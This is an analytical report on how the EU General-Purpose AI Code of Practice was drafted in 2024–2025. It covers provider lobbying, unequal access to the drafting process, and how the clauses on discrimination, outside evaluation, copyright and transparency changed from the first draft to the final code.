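| 19 December | Second draft; working groups 13–17 January, comments due 15 January, plenary 27 January | Workshops in the week of 20 January |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft; working groups in the week of 17 March, plenary 28 March, comments due 30 March | Workshops in the week of 24 March |
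| 2 May | Legal deadline passes without a final text | |
| June | | Companies receive a revised draft on systemic risk |
| 2 July | | Meeting to show companies the final version |
| 3 July | Final plenary hears a summary of the changes | |
| 10 July | The Commission publishes the code | |

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) shows that participants got the promised two weeks to comment on the first draft. They had 27 days for the second, including Christmas and New Year, and 19 days for the third.

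Written comments on the draft closed on 15 January, but the AI Office scheduled the working-group meetings on governance and copyright for 16 and 17 January. A publisher therefore had to finish its submission before hearing the chairs discuss the copyright measures. Providers were due to meet the chairs the following week, so they could still respond to the draft after the written deadline.

Participants had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February, but it came about three weeks late. The AI Office also postponed the final text, citing a need to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, by the academic publishers' association STM. But no fourth draft went to the Plenary for comment, so the extra time gave most participants no additional round of feedback.

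### What each group could do

Everyone in the Plenary could attend the meetings and comment in writing, but they had little chance to speak. Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had to submit questions in advance through Slido, a polling platform where others could vote for the questions they preferred, and that the AI Office normally took the ten most popular. During a meeting, they could not unmute themselves or type comments, and could only react with emojis. They could apply for a speaking slot, but the deadline sometimes passed before the document to be discussed was available.

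In *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the European Commission described the meetings more favourably, saying that participants could give verbal feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. Both descriptions could be accurate if a few people with speaking slots gave feedback while hundreds listened.

At ten questions a meeting, the 18 meetings would have covered about 180 questions, or fewer than one for every two organisations. Voting also favours widely shared concerns, so a detailed question about one method of testing a model would rarely reach the top ten, even if it exposed a serious flaw in the draft. For most participants, the main way to influence the text was therefore through written comments, which the hired consultants helped to review or summarise.

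Providers had these same channels plus the workshops. The chairs led the workshops and could base some of their guiding questions on the companies' own consultation submissions, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024). The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

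At the workshop of 23 October, three weeks before the first draft appeared, providers could discuss the code with its authors, while other groups had only their written answers to the consultation. The Commission said that both the consultation and the workshop informed the first draft. Meeting the authors early was an advantage for providers, but it can't have given them everything they wanted, because they objected strongly to that draft.

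Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported list of workshop invitations, so the list had a little over 30 names. It included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with European firms such as Mistral and Finland's SiloAI. It is unclear which of the invited companies attended which workshop or how much each said.

The AI Office promised in the call, and again in October, to share minutes of these workshops with everyone in the Plenary. In December it said that minutes had been taken and would follow. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said at the end of April 2025 that participants had not received them. The Commission holds about five sets of workshop minutes, so it probably wrote them but did not send them out.

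Civil society got one workshop of its own, after the third draft. In March, the chairs had announced plans for extra sessions for civil society and for companies that build on the models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told attendees that only minor changes were still possible.

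Companies could also meet the Commission privately, as Google did in January 2025. Other groups could ask for such meetings, and the European Writers' Council sent a private complaint to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. It is unclear how many private meetings each group obtained.

### The last three months

Unequal access is easiest to see between the end of March and early July 2025, when the Plenary had no current text to read. *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that on 10 June the Commission was talking to leading AI companies to secure their support for the code, although the companies had not yet seen the copyright part. Two weeks later, companies had a revised draft of the systemic-risk rules, according to *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *AI model providers invited to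 key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those invited to see the final version on 2 July.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked for The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted a strict code. Their article was an opinion piece arguing for one side, but Bertuzzi's reports support its main point about early access. The reports do not confirm that only US firms had the text, because the one on the revised draft refers to developers of general-purpose models as a whole.

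Seeing a text early helps a company because it can raise objections before the authors have committed themselves in public. It is harder to establish whether the companies won any changes this way. The version they saw in June was stricter in some respects than the March draft, so the chairs had not simply been making concessions.

The other participants had much less time than the companies, which had received their revised draft at least nine days before the plenary on 3 July. At the plenary, the other participants learned that the chairs had removed provisions requiring companies to publish some of their safety documents, because the Commission saw no basis for them in the Act. The next day, six organisations and four individuals were the first to sign a protest, which appears in the European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025). They argued that the Act and the EU treaties did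 provide a legal basis, and asked the chairs to restore the wording of an earlier draft. The Commission published the final code six days after the protest. The legal argument deserved a longer discussion, whether or not it was correct.

### Complaints about the process

Writers and publishers complained repeatedly from early on. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. The council complained to Virkkunen that the procedure was "rushed" and "highly inappropriate". On 21 March 2025 the council joined journalists and literary translators in a letter that described the third draft as "industry-friendly", according to the European Federation of Journalists' *Not fit for purpose* (2025).

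Many of these complaints mix procedure with substance. For example, creators' groups objected in a letter, which the European Federation of Journalists published, that a draft did not take their comments into account. A fair process can still reject comments, so this alone does not prove unequal treatment. The missing list and minutes are better evidence, because their absence put participants at a disadvantage regardless of who was right about copyright.

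Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, withdrew from the negotiations on 2 April. It objected to the lack of safeguards for the right to information and to the industry's "overwhelming influence", according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the draft had no concrete measure against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, and added, "We have not been heard", according to De La Feld's (2025) *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*.

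Other groups considered leaving but stayed. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that staying helped to legitimise the code but leaving might let its minimum requirements fall further. Staying also took a lot of work. Many organisations had one or two people to follow four working groups, read each draft and write comments, while a large company could assign a lawyer and an engineer to every chapter.

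### The replies from Google and the Commission

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that "model developers [were] heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". It was right about the numbers, since the invited providers were about 8% of the approved organisations. But the chairs decided what to write, without a Plenary vote, so a good argument from one company could count for more than one sentence repeated by 200 associations.

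Participant numbers mattered only in the Slido vote, which decided which questions the chairs answered in the large meetings. Providers could easily lose that vote to a coalition of publishers or rights groups, so they may have seen separate workshops as necessary.

The chairs seem to have listened to the companies. In a confidential joint response to the second draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, several providers thanked the chairs for considering their concerns about the first draft and acknowledged some clarifications. This is weak evidence, because lobbyists are usually polite to the people they want to persuade, but the creators' letters from the same period contain no comparable thanks.

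The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism through its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcements, which offered providers workshops "in addition to" their place in the Plenary. Regnier may have meant only the channels that everyone shared. The Commission would have defended itself better by admitting that providers had extra access and explaining why that was justified.

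### The case for separate workshops

The official justification for the provider-only meetings was that providers are the code's main addressees under Article 56. The article's loose wording allowed the AI Office to treat providers differently, but it does not require meetings that exclude everyone else.

A stronger reason to consult providers is their technical knowledge. If the chairs wanted every provider to repeat safety tests whenever a model changed, they would need to know how long the tests take, what counts as a change, and whether the results are reliable. Only a few companies have tried this on the largest models. Without asking them, the chairs would probably write some rules that were impossible to follow and others that were too easy. But independent testers and academics also know some of the answers, and could have challenged a company that exaggerated the difficulty.

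Trade secrets are a weaker reason for closed workshops than they first appear. A company will not want to describe its security arrangements or training methods to a thousand people, but it will hardly want to describe them to 30 competitors either, and the Chatham House rule would not stop those competitors from using what they heard. Confidential written answers or individual meetings with the chairs would protect secrets better. The workshops were better suited to discussing problems that all the companies shared, and much of that discussion could probably have taken place with others present.

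There was also a political reason, since a voluntary code is of limited use if the largest providers refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement may have been a compromise, in which civil society got a place the Act did not guarantee and providers got direct access to the authors.

The process was quite open for technical rule-making. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, point out that standards bodies usually allow limited public input and charge fees that can exclude smaller organisations, whereas for the code, independent experts mediated between a large and varied group. They also warn of tokenism, or including people for show. The single civil society workshop, held when little could change, fits that description better than the written consultations do.

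### Changing the procedure

The easiest improvement would be to publish the minutes of provider workshops. The AI Office could release them a week before written comments close, so that other participants could answer the companies' claims. Companies might then speak less freely, or the minutes might become too general to be useful. Listing each argument without naming the speaker would reduce the first problem, and a chair could check that the minutes were specific enough. The AI Office already promised minutes in 2024, so it would mainly need to set a fixed date for sending them.

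Giving other participants the same workshops as providers would take more of the chairs' time. About 350 organisations were outside the provider group, and at 30 to a workshop they would fill roughly a dozen sessions in every round, which is too much to ask of unpaid chairs. One session per round for civil society, one for rights holders and one for companies that build on the models would be manageable, but each group would have to choose delegates, and small or unusual organisations might lose out. Joint workshops would need fewer meetings. The Commission used them for its next code under the Act, on labelling AI-generated content, where the first sessions brought providers together with civil society and researchers, according to the European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025). Providers may be more guarded in front of other groups, so the chairs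 would still need a confidential channel for security details.

Longer deadlines would help organisations with few staff. Six weeks for each of three drafts would give participants a little over nine weeks more than they had in 2024 and 2025. The first code had a statutory date to meet, but a revision does not, so the delay would be easier to accept. However, the rules would take longer to catch up with new models, and companies would also have more time to lobby. A reliable calendar would bring some of the same benefit with almost no drawbacks, particularly if no comment period closed before the meeting on the same subject. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the rights group WITNESS, supports updating the three chapters separately, which would also let a small organisation concentrate on the one it knows. The chairs would then have to make sure that the chapters still fitted together.

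Funding is the most direct remedy for a shortage of staff. If a full-time post costs €80,000 a year, half a post at each of 30 organisations for nine months would cost about €900,000. The main objection is that the Commission would be choosing and paying some of its own critics. A group that depended on the money might hesitate to walk out as Reporters Without Borders did. Clear eligibility rules, such as a limit on an organisation's staff numbers, and an outside body to award the grants would reduce this risk but not remove it. The Commission could also pay the chairs, which would widen the choice of candidates but make the chairs more dependent on the Commission, which appoints them.

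The AI Office should also send any near-final text to all participants on the day it goes to companies. Restricting access to the June draft did not stop the press from describing it, and the AI Office could limit comments to errors and to changes since the previous version so that a thousand readers don't reopen settled questions. A two-week comment period would have fitted between late June, when companies received the revised draft, and publication on 10 July, and would have given participants enough time to argue about the deleted transparency provisions.

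## How the wording changed from the first draft to the final code

The chairs published three drafts before the final text, so readers can follow a clause through four versions. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) had 36 pages and mostly set out principles. Five weeks later, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024) added detail, examples of performance indicators, and boxes explaining the changes and the reasons for them. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) reorganised the text, and the final code followed four months later.

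The wording of individual clauses is a better guide to how strict each version was than the number of provisions, which fell partly because the chairs merged some of them. The first draft had 22 measures, the second 21 commitments, the third 18 and the final code 12.

| Clause | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
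| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Providers "will treat" it as a systemic risk | Providers "commit to treating" it as a systemic risk | On a list "for potential consideration" | Not among four specified risks, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights |
| Outside evaluation before release | "sufficient independent expert testing" | "qualified external assessors", for some risks only | Required "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" or the provider can find no evaluator |
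| Datasets from third parties | "reasonable copyright due diligence" | "due diligence", with checks on the supplier's assurances | "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about crawling | No specific measure |
| Crawling of piracy sites | "reasonable measures to exclude" them | "reasonable and proportionate measures to exclude" them | "reasonable efforts to exclude" those that European authorities recognise | Providers must exclude those that European authorities recognise |
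| Summary of the copyright policy | No commitment to publish one | Providers "commit to making publicly available" a summary | Providers "are encouraged" to publish one | Providers "are encouraged" to publish one |
| Safety frameworks and reports | Publish, with redactions | Publish these "or similar documents" | Publish relevant information "where necessary" | Publish summaries "if and insofar as necessary" |

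The chairs softened some clauses in March and made them firmer again by July, so the drafts did not become steadily weaker. The commitment to publish a copyright summary appeared only in the second draft, so a comparison that starts there shows more weakening than one that starts with the first draft.

### Discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights

In the first two drafts, the chairs partly decided which dangers companies whose models carry systemic risk had to examine, by listing risks that every such company had to treat as systemic. Both lists included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft gave the widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions as one example of discrimination. If thousands of employers screened applicants with the same biased model, someone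 it rejected unfairly at one company would probably face the same bias at the next.

Other risks to fundamental rights were in a weaker category from the first draft, in which the chairs wrote that providers "may identify" further risks, such as large-scale surveillance. Corporate Europe Observatory dates the split between mandatory and optional risks to the second draft, but that draft was slightly stricter on these risks than the first, because it required providers to "commit to considering" privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and other harms.

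Google and Microsoft wanted discrimination moved to the weaker category, and argued for this in confidential papers to member states that Corporate Europe Observatory later saw. The companies used identical wording, from which the campaign group concluded that they had coordinated their positions in detail. This is probably right, although a trade association or a shared adviser could also have supplied the sentence. Several providers had sent the chairs a joint response to the same draft, so they may well have shared text for governments too. Companies often coordinate their lobbying, but a ministry that receives two papers might take them for two independent opinions.

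In March, the chairs moved discrimination to a list of other risks "for potential consideration", as the companies had wanted. Providers had to assess it only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19 pointed out that the providers would decide what was foreseeable.

The legal argument for the change was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and small, simple models can discriminate too. The chairs had also made it easier to challenge treating discrimination as a systemic risk by describing it in the second draft as a risk from "model propensities", meaning a model's tendencies rather than its abilities.

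The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that this reading was too narrow. It said the most capable models amplify existing risks because so many applications build on them, and noted that the Act's preamble refers to international approaches that treat harmful bias and discrimination as risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights.

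Both readings are defensible, but the group's has a practical advantage. Companies give important decisions to a model because it is capable, so the scale of any discrimination is hard to separate from the model's abilities. The word "specific" still counts against the group's reading, and a cautious lawyer could have recommended the change without any pressure from Google or Microsoft.

The change also affected other parts of the code. Civil society groups warned in a joint letter, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), that outside assessors would examine only the risks that a provider had identified. Providers could also argue that they did not have to tell companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected. The signatories also objected to how the code treated child sexual abuse material and privacy violations. The chairs had never put these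 on the mandatory list, but in March they turned a commitment to consider them into a suggestion. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen the same month to express "great concern".

The chairs partly reversed this change in the final text. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) specifies four risks that every provider must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but a provider must also list other possible risks. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, explains that this list must draw on several types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights. The chapter's examples include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. The provider then analyses the risks on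 its list and decides which are systemic.

Google and Microsoft kept the main thing they had asked for, because no provider automatically has to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. Rights groups won back a duty to consider it. A provider that never considered discrimination would now struggle to show that it had followed the code, but one that considered it and concluded that the risk was not systemic would not have to do anything more about it. The value of the restored wording therefore depends on whether the AI Office questions such conclusions.

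### Evaluation by outsiders

In the first draft, the chairs required "sufficient independent expert testing" before a provider released a model with systemic risk. They had not decided when such testing would be unnecessary or who was qualified to do it, and asked participants for advice on both.

The answers conflicted. According to the chairs' note in the second draft, providers said the market for outside assessors was still immature and that testing could be onerous and unnecessary. They also feared the testing would turn into a system of approval before release. Some participants wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft.

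The chairs compromised by requiring outside assessment only for certain risks. A provider needed an outside assessor if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if its own staff lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk. A provider that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own tests and explain why. A provider could also reject an assessor's recommendations, as long as it recorded the disagreement in its report on the model.

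Two civil society groups disagreed about whether the third draft weakened the requirement for outside assessment. WITNESS (2025) thought it did, because companies could claim an exemption based on their internal expertise or because a model was "similarly safe" to another. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft as a whole was diluted, but that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves than under the second draft. They may have differed because WITNESS was looking at the range of exemptions and the institute at how easily a company could claim one. Industry was still dissatisfied, and at least one submission on the third draft asked the chairs to make outside assessment optional.

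It is not optional in the final code. Under the Safety and Security chapter, qualified independent evaluators must test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the provider's own tests. A provider can avoid this for a particular risk in only two ways:

- It can show that the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as a suitable reference model. The reference model must have gone through the code's full risk process or have been on the market before the code appeared. The provider must also know enough about it to make the comparison, which in practice means that it will usually be the provider's own model or one with published weights.
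- It can search for qualified evaluators and fail to appoint any, for example after a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company that releases a cheaper version of its existing model can probably skip outside evaluation for cyber offence if the new model has the same safeguards and does no better on tests of hacking skill. If the new model is better at finding flaws in software, the company will need an outside evaluator for that risk, even if it can claim the exemption for biological weapons.

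The first exemption is therefore hard to use for the most capable new models, which most need outside testing. The second is easier to abuse because a company sets evaluators' pay, time and access, and could make its search fail by offering unattractive terms. The AI Office could discourage this by asking to see the terms.

Providers argued unsuccessfully for voluntary testing, but they won exemptions that were not in the first draft. They can no longer avoid outside evaluators by having enough expertise in-house, the exemption to which WITNESS objected. The chairs also kept in the code a commitment for providers to give independent researchers access to models after release. They reported that few participants had objected to its first version, perhaps because testing after release cannot delay a launch.

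### Copyright

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, images and sound, much of it under copyright. EU law lets them copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis) if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. In a document for the Swedish government, the employers' federation BusinessEurope called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the code. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

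#### Datasets from third parties

In the first draft, providers had to carry out "reasonable copyright due diligence" before signing a contract for someone else's dataset, and the chairs encouraged them to ask how the supplier had respected rights holders' reservations.

The second draft required more of providers, although its heading referred only to "reasonable efforts". A provider had to seek assurances about the copyright status of the data, lawful access to it and compliance with the limits of the legal exceptions, then check whether they were plausible. If it lacked sufficient assurances, as it might for a public dataset, it had to examine random samples.

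In their papers to member states, Google and Microsoft objected to this measure and to the one on lawful access. They argued that the measures would make them prove their own compliance and so "reverse the burden of proof" in copyright cases. They exaggerated, because a voluntary code cannot change who has to prove infringement in court, and the chairs had ruled out a work-by-work check. But the performance indicators would have had larger companies document their assessments, and Google and Microsoft had reason to worry that rights holders might try to obtain those documents for a lawsuit.

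*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) replaced due diligence with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A provider using a third-party dataset now had only to find out whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The law firm Slaughter and May described this as a narrower commitment in *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. The final code has no specific measure on third-party datasets, so providers gained more from it than from the March draft.

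#### Crawling and piracy

The lawful-access measure changed in a similar way at first. The first draft required providers to "ensure" lawful access to protected content, and the second required them to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure it. In the third draft, the chairs replaced this general commitment with rules for web crawling. Providers could not bypass technical barriers such as paywalls, and they had to make reasonable efforts to avoid piracy sites.

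COMMUNIA (2025), an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, reported that the earlier measure was among the most contested in the second round. COMMUNIA itself thought some of the copyright measures were still too broad, so large companies were not the only participants who wanted a narrower chapter.

The new version left two gaps. The Swedish rights holders' group Rättighetsalliansen objected in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that providers could still crawl any pirate site that no court or authority had recognised as one. It pointed out that there are many such sites and that court proceedings are slow. The second gap was material that providers obtain without crawling. The association COMMUNIA criticised the narrower scope in *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), and the NGO Open Future warned that it would leave out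 downloads of pirated books. Meta had used LibGen, a database of 7.5 million such books, to train its Llama 3 model.

The final code requires providers to exclude the sites that European authorities recognise as piracy sites, rather than just make reasonable efforts to do so. The chairs also removed the words "best efforts" from the commitment to respect machine-readable reservations other than robots.txt. Both changes favoured rights holders. But the chairs left the two gaps open, and they widened the second by deleting the measure on third-party datasets. Copyright law still applies to downloaded books, and providers must still have a policy for obeying it, but the code gives little detail on what that policy should require.

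#### Infringing outputs and complaints

The third draft replaced a commitment to make "best efforts" to stop a model from memorising works and reproducing them with a promise of "reasonable efforts" to reduce infringing output. Peukert and Castets-Renard kept a separate ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model, although they exempted open-source models from it. Corporate Europe Observatory's account of the draft misleadingly presents the ban as having become the promise of reasonable efforts.

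The chairs strengthened that commitment in July. A provider must now put in place "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent its model from reproducing protected training content unlawfully. The chairs also kept the ban on infringing uses, and open-source providers must tell their users about it.

Rights holders did less well on complaints. The first draft only encouraged providers to accept them. The second required larger providers to accept complaints about the unauthorised use of particular works in training. From the third draft onwards, a complaint had to concern a breach of the code itself. A novelist who discovers that a company trained a model on her book must therefore identify a commitment that the company broke, which is difficult if she doesn't know how it obtained the book.

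### What the public sees and what only the AI Office sees

The first draft required providers to publish both their safety framework, which describes how they manage systemic risks in general, and their model reports, which apply that framework to particular models. They could redact anything that would increase systemic risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

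Providers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the Act. In the second draft, the chairs said they had responded by letting companies redact sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed this in the same words. The new concession let companies publish "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards many already released. The chairs also added indicators that made the commitment more precise, including publication of the model report within five days of release. They exaggerated how much they had changed, perhaps because they were eager to show providers that they had listened.

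In March the commitment to publish information became conditional, and providers had to publish only what was necessary for assessing and mitigating systemic risks. By the final plenary in July the chairs had removed some of these provisions, and participants and members of the European Parliament protested that month. The final code contains a commitment to publish summaries of the framework and model reports "if and insofar as necessary", so either the removal was only partial or the chairs reversed some of it in the last week.

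A provider can also leave out the summary of a model report if the model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. This makes sense for minor updates, but outsiders can't easily check a claim of similar safety without the report. The condition of necessity is a larger problem, because a company could argue that the public doesn't need a summary when the AI Office has the full documents.

The AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Providers must give it their full framework and a full report on each model. It can also request their technical documentation, which under the Transparency chapter includes information about training data, computing power and energy use. A late change added an exemption on energy reporting. The chairs encouraged providers to consider publishing the documentation but never required it.

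The chairs weakened two requirements to publish copyright information in the third draft and restored one of them in the final code. The second draft introduced a commitment to publish a summary of the copyright policy, which the third draft and the final code only encourage. COMMUNIA (2025) called this a regression and criticised a similar change to the rules on crawlers. The second draft required providers to publish the names of their crawlers and how the crawlers respond to robots.txt. Under the third, providers only had to take "reasonable measures" to help affected rights holders obtain such information, for example by publishing it. The final code again requires providers to publish it, but rights holders still have no right to see a company's copyright policy.

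### Smaller changes in both directions

Providers won two early changes to the reports they send to the AI Office. The first draft required them to submit each report before making the decision it concerned. Providers feared that this implied official approval, so the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release. The first draft also required companies to send the AI Office the same report they used internally. Some participants called this onerous and said it would harm internal decision-making, and the chairs removed the requirement. The objection has some force, because engineers who expect a regulator to read every word may write less candidly. But without the rule, a company could describe a risk differently to its board and to the AI Office.

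Some participants also objected that estimating a training run's computing power in advance, to see whether the model would cross the Act's threshold, would be an additional burden. The chairs kept the measure, answering that nobody was likely to start such an expensive run without an estimate.

The chairs dropped the performance indicators from the third draft and told participants not to expect any in the final version. Many would have been of little use. One set a target of written procedures for 100% of a provider's commitments, which a company could meet with poor procedures. Others would have been useful, such as a 30-day limit for giving outside assessors access to a released model. The chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and Peukert and Castets-Renard worked some of the copyright indicators into the measures. It is unclear who asked for the indicators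 to be removed.

Incident reporting became stricter. In the first two drafts, the chairs repeated the Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but set no deadlines. Under the final chapter, providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to 15 days for some other harms, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. In the second draft, providers had to focus on identifying other kinds of incident, which the chairs considered easier to detect than such breaches.

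Some participants outside the large companies also saw progress. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, had mixed views of the third draft. In its publication *EU AI Act*, the company welcomed the closer attention to how companies decide whether to release a model, and a requirement to consider past incidents. These changes got less attention than the disputes over discrimination and copyright, but they could affect a company's daily work just as much.

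### The claim that the drafts went beyond the Act

The companies most often objected that the code required more than the law does. Google and Microsoft wrote that its requirements "go beyond the scope of the AI Act", and Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

This argument was strongest on publication. Articles 53 and 55 require providers to give information to the AI Office and to companies that build on their models, but the only document providers must publish is the summary of training content. The Act is less clear on outside evaluation. Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who should do it, and the Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing. The chairs relied on that passage to justify a mixture of the two, but a company could equally read it as letting providers choose either one.

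The companies' argument that the code covered subjects outside the Act was weaker on copyright. Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law in general, which easily covers a measure on bought or borrowed datasets. The companies had a stronger complaint about how much checking the second draft required.

A code can also contain more than the legal minimum, since Article 56 calls for one that covers "at least" the duties in the two articles. But the Commission measures non-signatories against the code too, so the objection that it goes beyond the law is more reasonable than it would be if the code were purely voluntary. Still, not every detailed measure extends the law, because the code was meant to supply the detail.

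Rights groups, by contrast, argued that the code fell short of the Act, since the legislators had included fundamental rights in the definition of systemic risk. Each side quoted the part of the definition that supported its case. The chairs could probably have defended either outcome on discrimination, which left more room for lobbying than a clear rule would have.

### What a comparison of drafts can prove

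If a clause moves towards a company's position shortly after the company asks for the change, that is evidence of influence. The evidence is stronger if the request was specific, as it was on discrimination, because a particular change to a list is less likely to be a coincidence than a general softening of tone. It is stronger still if the drafters explain why they made the change.

In their December notes, the chairs attributed the new limits on outside evaluation partly to providers' concerns, and the later deadline for model reports entirely to those concerns. These notes are stronger evidence of influence than the identical wording in the lobby papers. The chairs made some of their most disputed changes in the third draft, in March, but its published commitments and copyright section have no such notes, so readers have to judge influence on those changes from their timing.

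Changes that followed industry requests may have had other causes. The Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs their own reason to change the wording on discrimination. The AI Office had also warned in the second draft that the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines, since the definition applies to all providers, not only signatories. Google and Microsoft had sent their papers to member states, whose representatives met the chairs separately, so a government may have passed on the request or independently agreed with it. Several of these causes could have contributed.

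The first draft is also an uncertain baseline for measuring the companies' influence. The chairs met providers three weeks before publishing it, so they may have left out measures that the companies had already resisted, in which case comparing the drafts would understate that influence. They may also have included ambitious measures expecting to give some away, and the comparison would then overstate it.

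Counting wins and losses doesn't solve this problem, because a tally gives every change the same weight. Dropping the measure on third-party datasets could affect millions of works, while the rule on publishing crawler names mainly helps rights holders who already know how to use it. Even a change that companies requested may improve the code, if the earlier wording was impractical or had no legal basis.

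For the next revision, the chairs could publish each draft with the changes marked and a short reason for every important one, as they did for much of the second draft. They could name the kinds of participant who asked for a change without identifying individual companies, which would protect confidential information about security. Marking and explaining the changes would add to the work of unpaid experts, who would be tempted to write vague explanations when time was short. AI Office staff could prepare the marked text, so the chairs would only have to write the reasons.

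The chairs should also publish their reasons for changes in the final version. The measure on third-party datasets disappeared between March and July 2025, when most participants had no draft to read. A published reason would have let them see whether the chairs had found a legal problem or made a concession.

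## Approving the code and persuading companies to sign

The chairs who wrote the code delivered the final text on 10 July 2025, but they could not give it legal effect. The Commission and the AI Board had to judge whether it was adequate, and the Commission needed companies to sign it. They had about three weeks, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

### The adequacy assessment

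The law at the time required the AI Office and the Board to decide whether the code adequately covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They did not have to consider whether the drafting had been fair or whether stricter rules would have been feasible. A code could therefore pass even if lobbying had weakened it, as long as it still adequately covered every duty.

The Commission gave a favourable opinion on 1 August, and the Board made a separate assessment. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission matched the code's twelve commitments to duties in the Act, including those on documentation, serious incidents and cybersecurity. In the safety chapter, it highlighted adversarial testing and simulations, and the requirement to use the results when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. According to the same database, the Commission concluded that the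 code contributes to the proper application of the Act, but left room for later monitoring and changes.

Matching the code's commitments to the Act's duties shows that the code has something on each subject, but it is less likely to reveal when a commitment contains an exemption the Act does not allow.

The assessors also had reasons to be lenient. The AI Office had chosen the chairs, organised the consultations and given legal advice on the drafts, so it was judging a text it had helped to shape. The Board was more detached, but it and its steering group on general-purpose models started work only at the end of 2024, after drafting had begun. If either body had found the code inadequate on 1 August, providers would have had no recognised code to follow when their duties began the next day.

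Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, who co-chair the European Parliament's working group on the Act, also supported the code, calling it a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). Benifei had objected in 2024 to the providers' role in the drafting, so his approval is better evidence than praise from the Commission would be. Both members also acknowledged intense lobbying.

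### One exemption and the whole code

Another member of Parliament thought the assessors had missed a breach of the Act. The law requires providers to document a model's energy consumption. If they don't know it, they can base the figure on the computing resources they used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, published by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The code's documentation form covers energy for training and, where applicable, for running the model. But a provider can claim an exemption if it lacks "critical information from compute or hardware provider", according to the Green Software Foundation, which promotes lower-emission software.

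A provider that rents its chips may well lack some information about its energy use, but it can usually make a rough estimate. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 chips that each draw at most 700 watts would use up to about 15,000 megawatt-hours over 90 days of training. This estimate could be far off, because the provider might not know how hard the chips worked or how much electricity the cooling took. But the Act accepts estimates, so missing information seems a poor reason not to give one.

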